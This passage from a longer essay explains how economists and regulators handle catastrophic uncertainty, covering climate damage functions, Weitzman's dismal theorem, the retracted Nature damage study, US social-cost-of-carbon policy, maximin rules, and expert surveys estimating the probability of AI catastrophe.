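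Other economists, with the same lack of data, have chosen very different damage functions. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) uses a function by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner that gives a loss of 26.5% at 6°C. Howard and Sterner's survey of damage estimates, *Few and not so far between*, describes the estimates above 4°C as speculative, yet its results depend heavily on how it treats them. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* tests two steeper curves, one with half of output lost at 6°C and the other with half lost at 4°C, where DICE-2023 gives a loss of 5.5%.

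Even a large loss looks tolerable in DICE because the economy keeps growing. If output grew by 2% a year for a century, it would be about 7.2 times as large, or 6.3 times after a 12.5% loss. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) argues that the model cannot produce an economic collapse however extreme the damage. DICE produces much faster emissions cuts when economists use a steeper damage curve and let warming harm capital and productivity as well as output, but they can't use it to study how an economy might break down. Measuring every harm as lost output is also a problem. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) cites Sterner and Persson's argument that the most worrying effects lie outside markets, such as the loss of ecosystems. More manufactured goods may not make up for such losses.

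*The comparative importance* found that the steeper curves raised the optimal carbon price surprisingly little compared with assumptions about how damage falls on rich and poor. This is probably because the planner in such a model knows the curve in advance and avoids the steep part, whereas real governments do not know where the steep part begins or how much warming their emissions will cause.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

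In the sea wall example, the expected cost was £27 million whether the probabilities came from tide records or from a guess. But in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found that scarce evidence can change a Bayesian's answer, and may outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after all climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Weitzman assumes constant relative risk aversion, a standard description of how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to richer and poorer people. Under it, the marginal utility of consumption (the value of one more unit) is C^−η, and η is often about 2. If η is 2, a society reduced to a tenth of today's consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much as people do today. The amount that people should give up now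 to guarantee one extra unit in the future is

E[M] = β × E[C^−η] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where Y is the natural logarithm of C, β discounts the future, and E means the expected value.

Suppose first that Y follows a bell curve with a known mean m and a known spread s. The answer is then finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−ηm + ½η²s²)

Now suppose that nobody knows s. Economists must infer it from n observations, which could be the findings of n studies, and from a prior. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^−k, which favours no particular scale, and k stands for the strength of the prior knowledge. The next step is to average the bell curves over every value of s, weighting each value by its probability given the data. If v is the average squared distance of the observations from m, the result is

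f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − m)² ÷ (n × v)]^(−(n + k)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution. Near the middle it looks almost the same as a bell curve, but it has fat tails, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The fat tails come from the small chance that s is much larger than the data suggest. A few observations can't rule this out, because disasters are so rare that few would appear in the sample even if s were large.

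Far out in the bad tail, the probability density falls roughly as the distance to the power −(n + k), while marginal utility rises exponentially. The table shows the product of the two for η = 2, first with little knowledge (n + k = 5) and then with more (n + k = 10). The density is scaled to 1 in the first row.

| Consumption falls to | Marginal utility | Product, little knowledge | Product, more knowledge |
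|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 313 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 4,115 | 17 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 97,656 | 95 |
| 1/100,000 | 10 billion | 3.2 million | 1,024 |

With more knowledge, the product falls at first, then soon starts rising and never stops. Expected marginal utility, summed over the whole tail, is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations. Taken literally, this would mean people should give up almost anything today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future.

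Weitzman did not take it literally. He set a floor under consumption, which he called D for "death", and tied it to the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of dying:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

Here λ is the value of a statistical life, or of civilisation, as a multiple of consumption per person. If η is 2, the floor is about 1/100 of today's consumption when λ is 100, roughly the multiple for one human life, and about 1/1,000 when λ is 1,000. Under the dismal theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ does, for any fixed n and k.

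The table shows how much the floor matters. With little knowledge, the rows down to 1/100 sum to 413, and including one more row raises the total to about 4,500. With more knowledge, the same change raises the total only from 110 to 127. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis may therefore serve well enough where evidence is plentiful, but where it is scarce, the result depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to estimate.

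To show that the problem also arose in practice, Weitzman combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had reviewed in 2007. After adding an allowance for carbon released by thawing soils, he estimated that doubling greenhouse gases would carry a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and said their crudeness was part of his point. A physical limit on warming would not have fixed the calculation, because he thought the damage at high temperatures was just as uncertain as the temperatures.

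### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions "are limited" and do not cover a wide range of uncertain situations. The expected loss is infinite only if the distribution has a fat tail that extends to zero consumption and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and economists can calculate it in the usual way.

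Robert Pindyck, an MIT economist who debated the theorem with both men in a 2011 symposium, rejected the assumption that marginal utility can rise without limit. An extra loaf of bread can't be infinitely valuable to anyone, and a society that acted as if it were would spend nearly all its income on preventing even tiny chances of ruin from the climate, an asteroid or a virus. He also argued that once marginal utility has a ceiling, fat tails need not justify more spending than thin ones.

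Suppose one forecast gives consumption a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of its current level and a 0.1% chance of falling to a thousandth. Another gives it a 3% chance of falling to a tenth and no chance of anything worse. Without a ceiling on marginal utility, these dangers add about 1,001 to expected marginal utility in the first forecast and 3 in the second. With a ceiling of 100, they add 1.1 and 3, so the second forecast now justifies more precaution than the first, even though it excludes the extreme disaster.

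Pindyck's objection rules out the infinite result, but Weitzman had already abandoned that result by setting a floor. He warned that economists who remove the infinity with a floor, a ceiling or a truncated distribution get a finite number that depends on where they set the bound. In the example, a ceiling of 10,000 would have given 11 for the first forecast and 3 for the second, reversing the order again. The replies gave no reason to prefer one ceiling to another. Weitzman (2011) wrote in the symposium that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities, and the idea that holds up best against the criticism is that the result is sensitive to an arbitrary bound.

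The theorem has fewer implications for climate policy than its name suggests. E[M] is the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, but a carbon tax doesn't guarantee any consumption. It makes some disasters less likely, at a cost, and economists still have to estimate how much less likely. The same reasoning would also favour food stores, vaccines or any other protection against ruin, so it can't show how to divide money among them.

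### Using the model without trusting the odds

Some researchers still use this kind of model but no longer assume that its probabilities are right. Heal and Millner (2015) recommend methods that use probabilities of different quality without merging them into one distribution, and discuss how to apply these methods to integrated assessment models.

*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) adds an uncertain climate threshold to a version of DICE and compares expected utility with other decision rules. One of these, called limited degree of confidence, takes a weighted average of a policy's expected result and its result in the worst few per cent of cases. The less the planner trusts the probabilities, the more weight the worst cases get.

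The sea wall table illustrates such a rule. With the engineers' original probabilities, the worst 5% of cases are exactly those with a large rise in sea level. If the council gives equal weight to the overall expected cost and the cost in those cases, the low wall scores 113.5, the high wall 92.6 and the staged wall 78.25, so the council builds the staged wall. It would make the same choice for any weight on the worst cases between about 0.18 and 0.74, so it doesn't need to know exactly how much it distrusts the engineers' probabilities.

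McInerney and colleagues found that the rules that gave extra weight to bad cases led to more near-term spending on emissions cuts. They call a strategy robust if it gives up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. The DICE-2023 results suggest that this trade may be possible, since the 2°C limit costs so little compared with the supposed optimum.

Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues compared two other methods in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012). One was RDM, the method from the Colorado study. The other was info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. An info-gap analyst starts from a best estimate, ũ, and asks how wrong it could be before a plan fails. In symbols, the robustness of plan *q* is

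α̂(q) = the largest α for which plan q meets its standard at every u in U(α, ũ)

where U(α, ũ) is the set of all values within a distance α of the estimate. The analyst needs no probabilities and prefers the plan with the largest α̂.

Suppose a government wants to lose no more than 10% of output, and its best estimate of the damage coefficient is 0.0035. Plan A holds warming to 3°C, so it meets the standard unless the coefficient exceeds 0.0111, about 3.2 times the estimate. Plan B allows more warming but includes an emergency programme that starts when damage is clearly worse than expected. It fails between 0.005 and 0.006, where damage is too high to accept but too low to start the programme, and meets the standard again from 0.006 to 0.05. An info-gap analyst chooses Plan A, because Plan B first fails at only 1.4 times the estimate.

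Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects to this feature. His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) includes a draft of the comparison by Hall and colleagues. α̂ measures how a plan performs near the best estimate, and the search stops at the first failure. Yet info-gap's supporters recommend the method for severe uncertainty, when that estimate may be little more than a guess. If the true coefficient could be anywhere up to 0.05, Plan B succeeds over far more of the range, but an analyst relying on α̂ would not learn this.

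The objection is right about severe uncertainty, but it is weaker when people have some reason to trust the estimate. A planner might well care more about a coefficient of 0.0055 than one of 0.04. RDM analysts avoid the problem by sampling widely from the start, though their results can depend on the range they choose, as in the Colorado basin. Hall and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar but not identical advice on emissions, which is somewhat reassuring for planners who must choose between them, at least in this problem.

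### A confident estimate and its retraction

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used about 40 years of records from some 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without climate change, with a likely range of 11 to 29%. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) gives the cost as $38 trillion a year by 2049.

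DICE-2023 gives a loss of only 1.4% of output at 2°C of warming. Part of the difference arises because warming in DICE removes a share of each year's output, whereas Kotz and colleagues estimated effects on growth, which can accumulate. If growth falls from 2% to 1.5% a year, output after 75 years is 31% lower than it would have been. A small error in the estimated effect on growth can accumulate in the same way.

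Central banks soon began using the study. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central bankers and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks can use to test their finances. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that the network based its updated estimates of economic damage on the study.

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critical commentaries. One traced much of the result to Uzbekistan, whose economic data from 1995 to 1999 had skewed the estimates, according to *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025). Excluding Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%.

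The other criticism was that the uncertainty range was too narrow. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so 1,600 regions do not provide 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. In Weitzman's terms, Kotz and colleagues used too large an *n*, which made the tails of their distribution too thin.

The researchers told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". They corrected the Uzbek data, changed their method and released a new version. The Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) presented this version as open to scrutiny by other scientists. The central estimate of losses by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened to between 6% and 31%. The estimated chance that damage under high and low emissions would differ by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. *Nature* judged the changes too large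 for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for peer review.

How much the errors matter depends on the decision. The institute maintains that damage by mid-century still exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, and a government deciding whether to cut them might make the same choice whether the loss is 17% or 19%. But a bank deciding how much capital to hold against climate losses in 2100 needs to know whether the loss is nearer 62% or 23%. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Roger Pielke (2025), a longstanding critic of such research, complains that *Nature* took more than 18 months to act after first learning of the flaws. But other researchers found the errors because they had access to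 the data and could repeat the calculation.

The central banks' mistake is easier to avoid than the error in the Uzbek data. The banks took their estimate of damage from one new paper in a field where published estimates differ enormously. If they had run each scenario with several damage functions, they could have seen how much of their projected loss depended on that paper.

### The debate in 2026

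The retraction removed one of the highest estimates, but critics still doubted the lower ones. In February 2026, the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, based on the judgement of 68 climate scientists. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, said current models "systematically underestimate climate damages" because they omit thresholds, cascading failures and compounding shocks, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026).

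The report makes three more specific criticisms. Economists usually treat warming as a "marginal shock" to an otherwise stable economy (quoted in Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume*). They relate damage to average global temperature, although people suffer from local heatwaves, floods and droughts. They also measure damage in gross domestic product, which can rise after a disaster because rebuilding counts as output (The Independent's *Climate crisis could cause global financial crash*).

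Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge some of these gaps, including that most of the studies they surveyed leave out extreme events and social unrest. To account for everything excluded, they add a loss of 0.5% of output at 3°C of warming. The climate scientists who wrote the report have good reason to think this is too little, but they can't say by how much. They know how ice sheets and rainfall may change, but have no special knowledge of how quickly factories relocate or farmers switch crops.

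Estimates of economic losses now vary widely even for moderate warming. Common Dreams cites a January 2026 report from the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, which warned that 2°C of warming by 2050 could reduce projected output by 25%, about 18 times the loss in DICE-2023. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the world could lose a third of its output at 3°C, against 3.1% in DICE-2023. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the damage function as the "most contested object" in models such as DICE. The dispute used to be sharpest about temperatures the world might never reach, but it now extends to 2°C, which could arrive within the working life of people who are choosing power stations today.

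*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026) uses several damage functions instead of choosing one as correct. They include the DICE-2023 function, two based on Howard and Sterner's work, and others in which warming changes the rate of economic growth. Policies designed to perform well across the models cut emissions faster, which agrees with what McInerney and colleagues found by changing the decision rule.

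Analysts who use many models still need to judge them. Under some of the growth-based functions, the benefits of warming to the coldest countries, such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland, can reach thousands of times their baseline output. Gains that large are not a sound basis for planning. An analyst who includes such a function must limit its influence, and one who leaves it out must explain why a function that projects equally steep losses should stay in.

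## The social cost of carbon in United States regulation

United States officials have used DICE and similar models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars that one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide does to society over all the years it affects the climate. Federal agencies use this estimate to compare the benefits of a regulation with its costs. If a fuel-economy rule prevents 10 million tons of emissions and the social cost of carbon is $50 a ton, the agency adds $500 million to the rule's benefits.

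Agencies began regularly putting a dollar value on carbon dioxide emissions because of a 2008 court ruling. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sent a fuel-economy rule back to the Department of Transportation, which had given no value to cutting emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero", as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recounts in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023).

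At first, each agency chose its own figures. In one rule, the Transportation Department valued the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at $2 within the United States and $33 worldwide. In 2009, the Obama administration brought the agencies together to agree on common values, which they published in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010).

### From $21 to $190 a ton

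The group ran a model once, then ran it again with a little more carbon dioxide in one year, and compared the damage in all later years. In symbols,

SCC = (1 ÷ ΔE) × Σ [D₁(t) − D₀(t)] ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here ΔE is the extra emissions in tons, D₁(t) and D₀(t) are the damage t years later with and without them, and r is the discount rate. The group used three models (DICE, PAGE and FUND), five scenarios for growth and emissions, and three discount rates. For each combination, it ran the model 10,000 times, drawing random values for uncertain quantities such as climate sensitivity.

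The discount rate has a large effect because much of the damage is far in the future. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%. For a ton emitted in 2010, the group's average estimate was $5 at 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. It treated the 3% figure as central. The estimate rises for later emissions because each extra ton does more harm when the world is already warmer.

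The table gives the main official values for a ton emitted in or around 2020. The first is in 2007 dollars, the second in 2011 dollars and the last in 2020 dollars, so inflation explains a small part of the differences.

| Year set | Price per ton | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2013 | $46 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017 | $1 to $7 | 7% to 3% | Mainly within the United States |
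| 2021 (interim) | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 (EPA) | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |

In 2013, the group switched to newer versions of the three models without changing its own assumptions, and its estimate rose by about three quarters, according to a summary table from the EPA. In 2017, the first Trump administration disbanded the group and told agencies to reconsider how they treated discount rates and harm to other countries. This lowered the estimate to between $1 and $7, according to *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). The Biden administration revived the group, which in 2021 restored the earlier values, adjusted for inflation, while it worked on new ones.

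The EPA finished its own update first. It used new projections of population and income, a newer climate model and three new estimates of damage. Its figure of $190 is more than three times the interim value (EPA, 2024). Discounting accounts for much of the difference, since the figure falls to $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% and rises to $340 at 1.5%. These are starting rates, which decline over time because future interest rates are uncertain.

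### A percentile for catastrophe

The interagency group also published a fourth value in 2010, $65 a ton, which was the 95th percentile of the model runs at a 3% discount rate. The group included it to represent "higher-than-expected impacts" in the tail of the distribution. Agencies could use it to see whether a rule looked better if climate change turned out worse than average.

Of the three models, DICE and PAGE made some allowance for catastrophe and FUND made none. Across the five scenarios, the 95th percentile of the estimates was $82 to $142 in PAGE, $42 to $71 in DICE and $19 to $43 in FUND. The group gave the models equal weight and pooled their results, so the official "high" value of $65 was lower than PAGE's 95th percentile in every scenario.

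A percentile is only the result at a given position in a ranked list. If no model includes the collapse of an ice sheet, neither the average nor the 95th percentile reflects it. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely runs, with harm of $1 a ton in the first, $2 in the second and so on up to $100. The average is $50.50 and the 95th percentile is $95. If the modellers then include a collapse that adds $2,000 a ton to the harm in each of the two worst runs, the average rises to $90.50, but the 95th percentile is still $95. The 95th percentile can therefore miss even a catastrophe that the modellers include, if it occurs in fewer than 5% of the runs.

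The group acknowledged much of this, listing "incomplete treatment of potential catastrophic damages" among the limits of its work, with the Atlantic overturning circulation and the West Antarctic Ice Sheet as examples. It also cited Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply, and concluded that economists would have to do more research before regulators could account for such risks. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) found that the group's model runs did not produce a probability distribution that fully described the uncertainty. It recommended that the group publish a low value beside the high one at every discount rate. That would have made the presentation more balanced, but both values would still have been percentiles of the same incomplete distribution.

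In 2023, the EPA dropped the percentile and built risk aversion into the averages instead. Under the same kind of formula that Weitzman used, a dollar of damage counts for more in futures where people are poorer. If η in that formula is 1.4, a value within the common range in recent studies, a dollar lost counts about 2.6 times as much when consumption has halved. This method is better than the percentile for valuing the disasters that the models contain. The EPA said that its η might be too low to reflect people's dislike of risk, for which some researchers suggest values between 2 and 10.

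The EPA acknowledged that its estimate still left out most effects of changing rainfall, most damage from extreme weather, and sudden losses from crossing thresholds in nature or society. One study it cited found that including eight tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon by about 25%, mainly through extra warming. The study did not count the species that would be lost if the Amazon rainforest died back. The EPA wrote that leaving out such damage implicitly values it at zero, and that $190 was therefore probably too low.

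### The 2025 guidance

In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, "Unleashing American Energy", in which he disbanded the interagency group again, withdrew its estimates, and told the EPA to consider removing the calculation from all federal regulation and permitting. He criticised the calculation's logic and scientific basis, and objected that no legislation provided for it. The Transportation Department stopped using the estimates on 29 January, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, said the Biden administration had used the measure to advance its climate agenda "in a way that imposed major costs".

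Agencies that still had to make an estimate were to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the government's rules for cost-benefit analysis, instead of a 2023 revision that favoured lower discount rates for effects on later generations. The 2003 version has default rates of 3% and 7%, although the White House budget office had said in 2015 that 7% was not appropriate for effects that span generations.

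On 5 May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations for the White House, issued detailed instructions in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly required, and normally to count only effects within the United States. He expected the cases in which they would have to put a dollar value on emissions to be "few to none". If appeals courts required an agency to count tons of emissions, it should still not convert them into dollars. If a court also required a dollar value, the agency should ask the Justice Department whether the government could decline to follow that precedent.

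Clark's main reason was that the uncertainties were "too great". He argued that dollar values would mislead the public and reduce confidence in the government. Officials would also end up balancing very uncertain benefits against costs that they could measure much better. He listed eight uncertainties:

- whether human emissions are causing changes in the climate, and how far
- how those changes affect the environment and the economy
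- how the climate and the economy interact
- future economic growth in every country
- future world population
- new technology for cutting emissions or adapting
- the effect of emissions on the regulated American companies
- the right discount rate

The first item is the weakest, since the IPCC called human influence on warming unequivocal in its last assessment. Most of the others are real, and economists who support the calculation acknowledge them. The disagreement over the discount rate is partly about how to value outcomes, so more research would not fully settle it. Agencies must also choose a rate, because they need one to add up the costs of any regulation that lasts for decades.

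The official figures give Clark some support. Within six years, the government valued the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at as little as $1 and as much as $190, and much of the gap came from choices about discounting and whose harm to count. A citizen could reasonably distrust a price that changes so much with each election. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that some members of Congress doubt that the method follows federal guidance, while others think the figures are too low.

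### Leaving harm out of the sum

Critics reply that when an agency leaves a harm out of its calculation, it counts that harm as zero. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported on the guidance that month under a headline that made this point.

Suppose a hypothetical rule would cost companies $1 billion a year, prevent 10 million tons of emissions, and bring $200 million of other benefits, such as cleaner air. Its total benefits would be $2.1 billion with carbon valued at $190 a ton, far more than the cost, but $710 million at $51 a ton, less than the cost. If the agency put no value on the carbon, the benefits would be $200 million, the same as at a price of zero.

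Agencies can decline to price a harm without denying that it exists, and they often describe benefits they cannot measure and let officials weigh them by judgement. Clark could defend his position on these grounds if he had asked agencies to do the same for climate change, but he told them to give emissions the least consideration that the law allows, which leaves officials little to weigh. Uncertainty about the price also does not justify favouring zero, because the EPA thought its estimate was more likely to be too low than too high.

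An agency can avoid using either a doubtful price or a price of zero by reporting the break-even value. The invented rule is worth its cost if a ton does at least $80 of harm. Officials then have to decide only whether the harm is above or below $80, which is easier than agreeing on a single figure. Bloom made the same kind of calculation for the Colorado River.

The 2003 circular also advises agencies that cannot judge the relative likelihood of several scenarios to present results for a range of plausible ones, along with any evidence about which is most likely (quoted in Farber 2022, *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*). An agency following this advice could show the invented rule's results at $1, $51 and $190 a ton. Clark returned agencies to the 2003 circular but ruled out using it this way for greenhouse gases.

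The social cost of carbon matters less to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if the agency no longer regulates carbon. Law360's *EPA's Climate Retreat Sidelined As Justices Weigh State Torts* describes the administration's moves to renounce its authority over greenhouse gases. In August 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) quoted an environmental lawyer who accused the EPA of "trying to have their cake and eat it, too". The agency formally rescinded its carbon rules for power plants in mid-September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump's EPA Rollback May Complicate Its Own Supreme Court Climate Strategy*.

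The Supreme Court scheduled *Suncor v. Boulder* for argument on 5 October 2026. The case concerns whether state and local governments can sue fossil fuel companies over the costs of climate disasters. The administration has argued that only the EPA has authority over greenhouse gases, which is harder to defend while the EPA is giving up that authority. The case will not decide how agencies should value a ton of carbon dioxide. That choice still affects decisions outside the EPA, such as fuel-economy standards, appliance efficiency standards and pipeline permits.

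### Farber's methods for regulators

Daniel Farber, a legal scholar, proposed in 2022 that the government tell agencies what to do when they face a possible catastrophe without reliable probabilities. His examples include climate tipping points, pandemics from new viruses and "runaway AI". He thought the 2003 circular was right to recommend scenarios, but the circular did not explain how to construct them or what to do with the results.

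Among the methods he reviewed, Farber especially liked α-maxmin. It resembles Hurwicz's rule from the sea wall example, but each model supplies an expected result instead of a single outcome. The regulator scores an option as

score = α × (worst expected result) + (1 − α) × (best expected result)

where α measures pessimism. Farber imagines two models of the same decision, one with an expected harm of $1 billion and the other with $10 billion. At an α of 0.7, the score is $7.3 billion. If a rule would prevent all of the harm at a cost of $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it for any α above about 0.44.

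Farber values α-maxmin because it needs only simple arithmetic and makes the value judgement explicit. An elected official has to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. The method also counts the benefits that precaution might sacrifice. If a technology could do great good as well as great harm, α-maxmin favours strict precaution only when α is high.

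He also thought robust decision making, the method from the Colorado study, particularly promising. In a related approach, safe minimum standards, regulators reject any option known to be dangerous before comparing the rest, though Farber notes considerable controversy about whether it is valid. Some economists apply a similar idea to carbon and would set its price high enough to keep the world far from 6°C of warming, without first estimating the damage at that temperature. This is a form of satisficing, with the temperature limit as the standard.

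Farber wanted agencies to bring these methods into ordinary practice by borrowing the structure they already used for uncertainty in environmental impact statements. Officials and courts were familiar with that structure. He asked only that agencies explain which method they had used and why, and did not claim that any method gave the right answer.

### When maximin makes sense

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the office that Clark later headed, is a leading critic of its broad versions. Nearly every choice carries some danger, so a rule that forbids all serious dangers would forbid both regulating and not regulating.

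Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. Farber traces several versions of his view, ranging from merely taking unlikely catastrophes into account, to paying for a margin of safety, to identifying the worst case and trying to eliminate it. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called maximin a bad rule for most regulation. He thought it could make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators cannot assign it a probability, but he advised caution if eliminating the danger would be extremely costly or sacrifice very large gains.

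The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had set out stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls's defence of maximin. Decision-makers should use the rule only if they have no probabilities they can trust, care relatively little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and would face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

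Climate policy fits these conditions only partly. The probability of ice-cliff collapse is unknown, and its consequences could be unacceptable. But people in a poor country might care a great deal about the growth they would lose if energy became more expensive. A rich country choosing between two comfortable levels of income meets the condition about gains much more easily.

### Catastrophe on both sides

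The hardest cases for maximin are those in which every option could end in disaster. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Spraying might disrupt the monsoon, and not spraying might let an ice sheet collapse. The table gives hypothetical losses as a percentage of world output.

| | Best case | Worst case |
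|---|---|---|
| Allow spraying | 2 | 30 |
| Forbid spraying | 5 | 25 |

Maximin still recommends forbidding spraying, because a 25% loss is less bad than a 30% loss. But it compares only the size of the two disasters, regardless of how plausible each one is. Gardiner's principle avoids this mistake because it does not apply when forbidding spraying also has an unacceptable outcome. This leaves the government without guidance from the principle in a case where it badly needs guidance.

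Suppose a scientist describes a worse collapse, in which forbidding spraying would cost 40% of output. If the government adds this outcome to the table, maximin switches from forbidding spraying to allowing it. Farber's method has the same weakness. With the original figures, it favours allowing spraying for any α below 0.375 and forbidding it above that. With the new outcome included, it favours allowing spraying at every α. The government could therefore reach either decision by choosing which outcomes to include.

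Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes and Farber's question about plausible cases are meant to prevent this. Calling an outcome unrealistic amounts to giving it a very low probability, so regulators would still be relying on probabilities, but a rough judgement requires much less knowledge than a number. Regulators could test whether a catastrophe is realistic by asking whether scientists can describe how it would happen and have credible evidence for the main steps. Ice-cliff collapse would probably pass that test, although the evidence for it is limited. The test is harder to apply to runaway AI, because nobody can yet study the system that would do the harm.

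Even a good test leaves borderline cases, and maximin gives a case full weight if it barely passes and none if it barely fails. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing what they would decide with and without each disputed catastrophe. In the spraying example, readers would see that the choice depends on whether the worse collapse is possible, and the government would know what to ask its scientists first.

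## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe

Clark told American agencies to stop putting a price on carbon because the uncertainties were too great. Researchers who worry about AI have often done the opposite, asking experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026, but he thought a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

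### Asking the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the institute recruited specialists in the risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, about half of them in each group. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

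The AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They add that months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants, despite financial incentives to persuade others.

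In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptical and worried groups in that study were much closer about the very long run, giving median estimates of 30% and 40% that AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years. Part of their dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come.

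AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

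The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1% and 25%.

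The 10% response rate could bias the results if people who think about catastrophe are more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underrate the method because of misunderstandings. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

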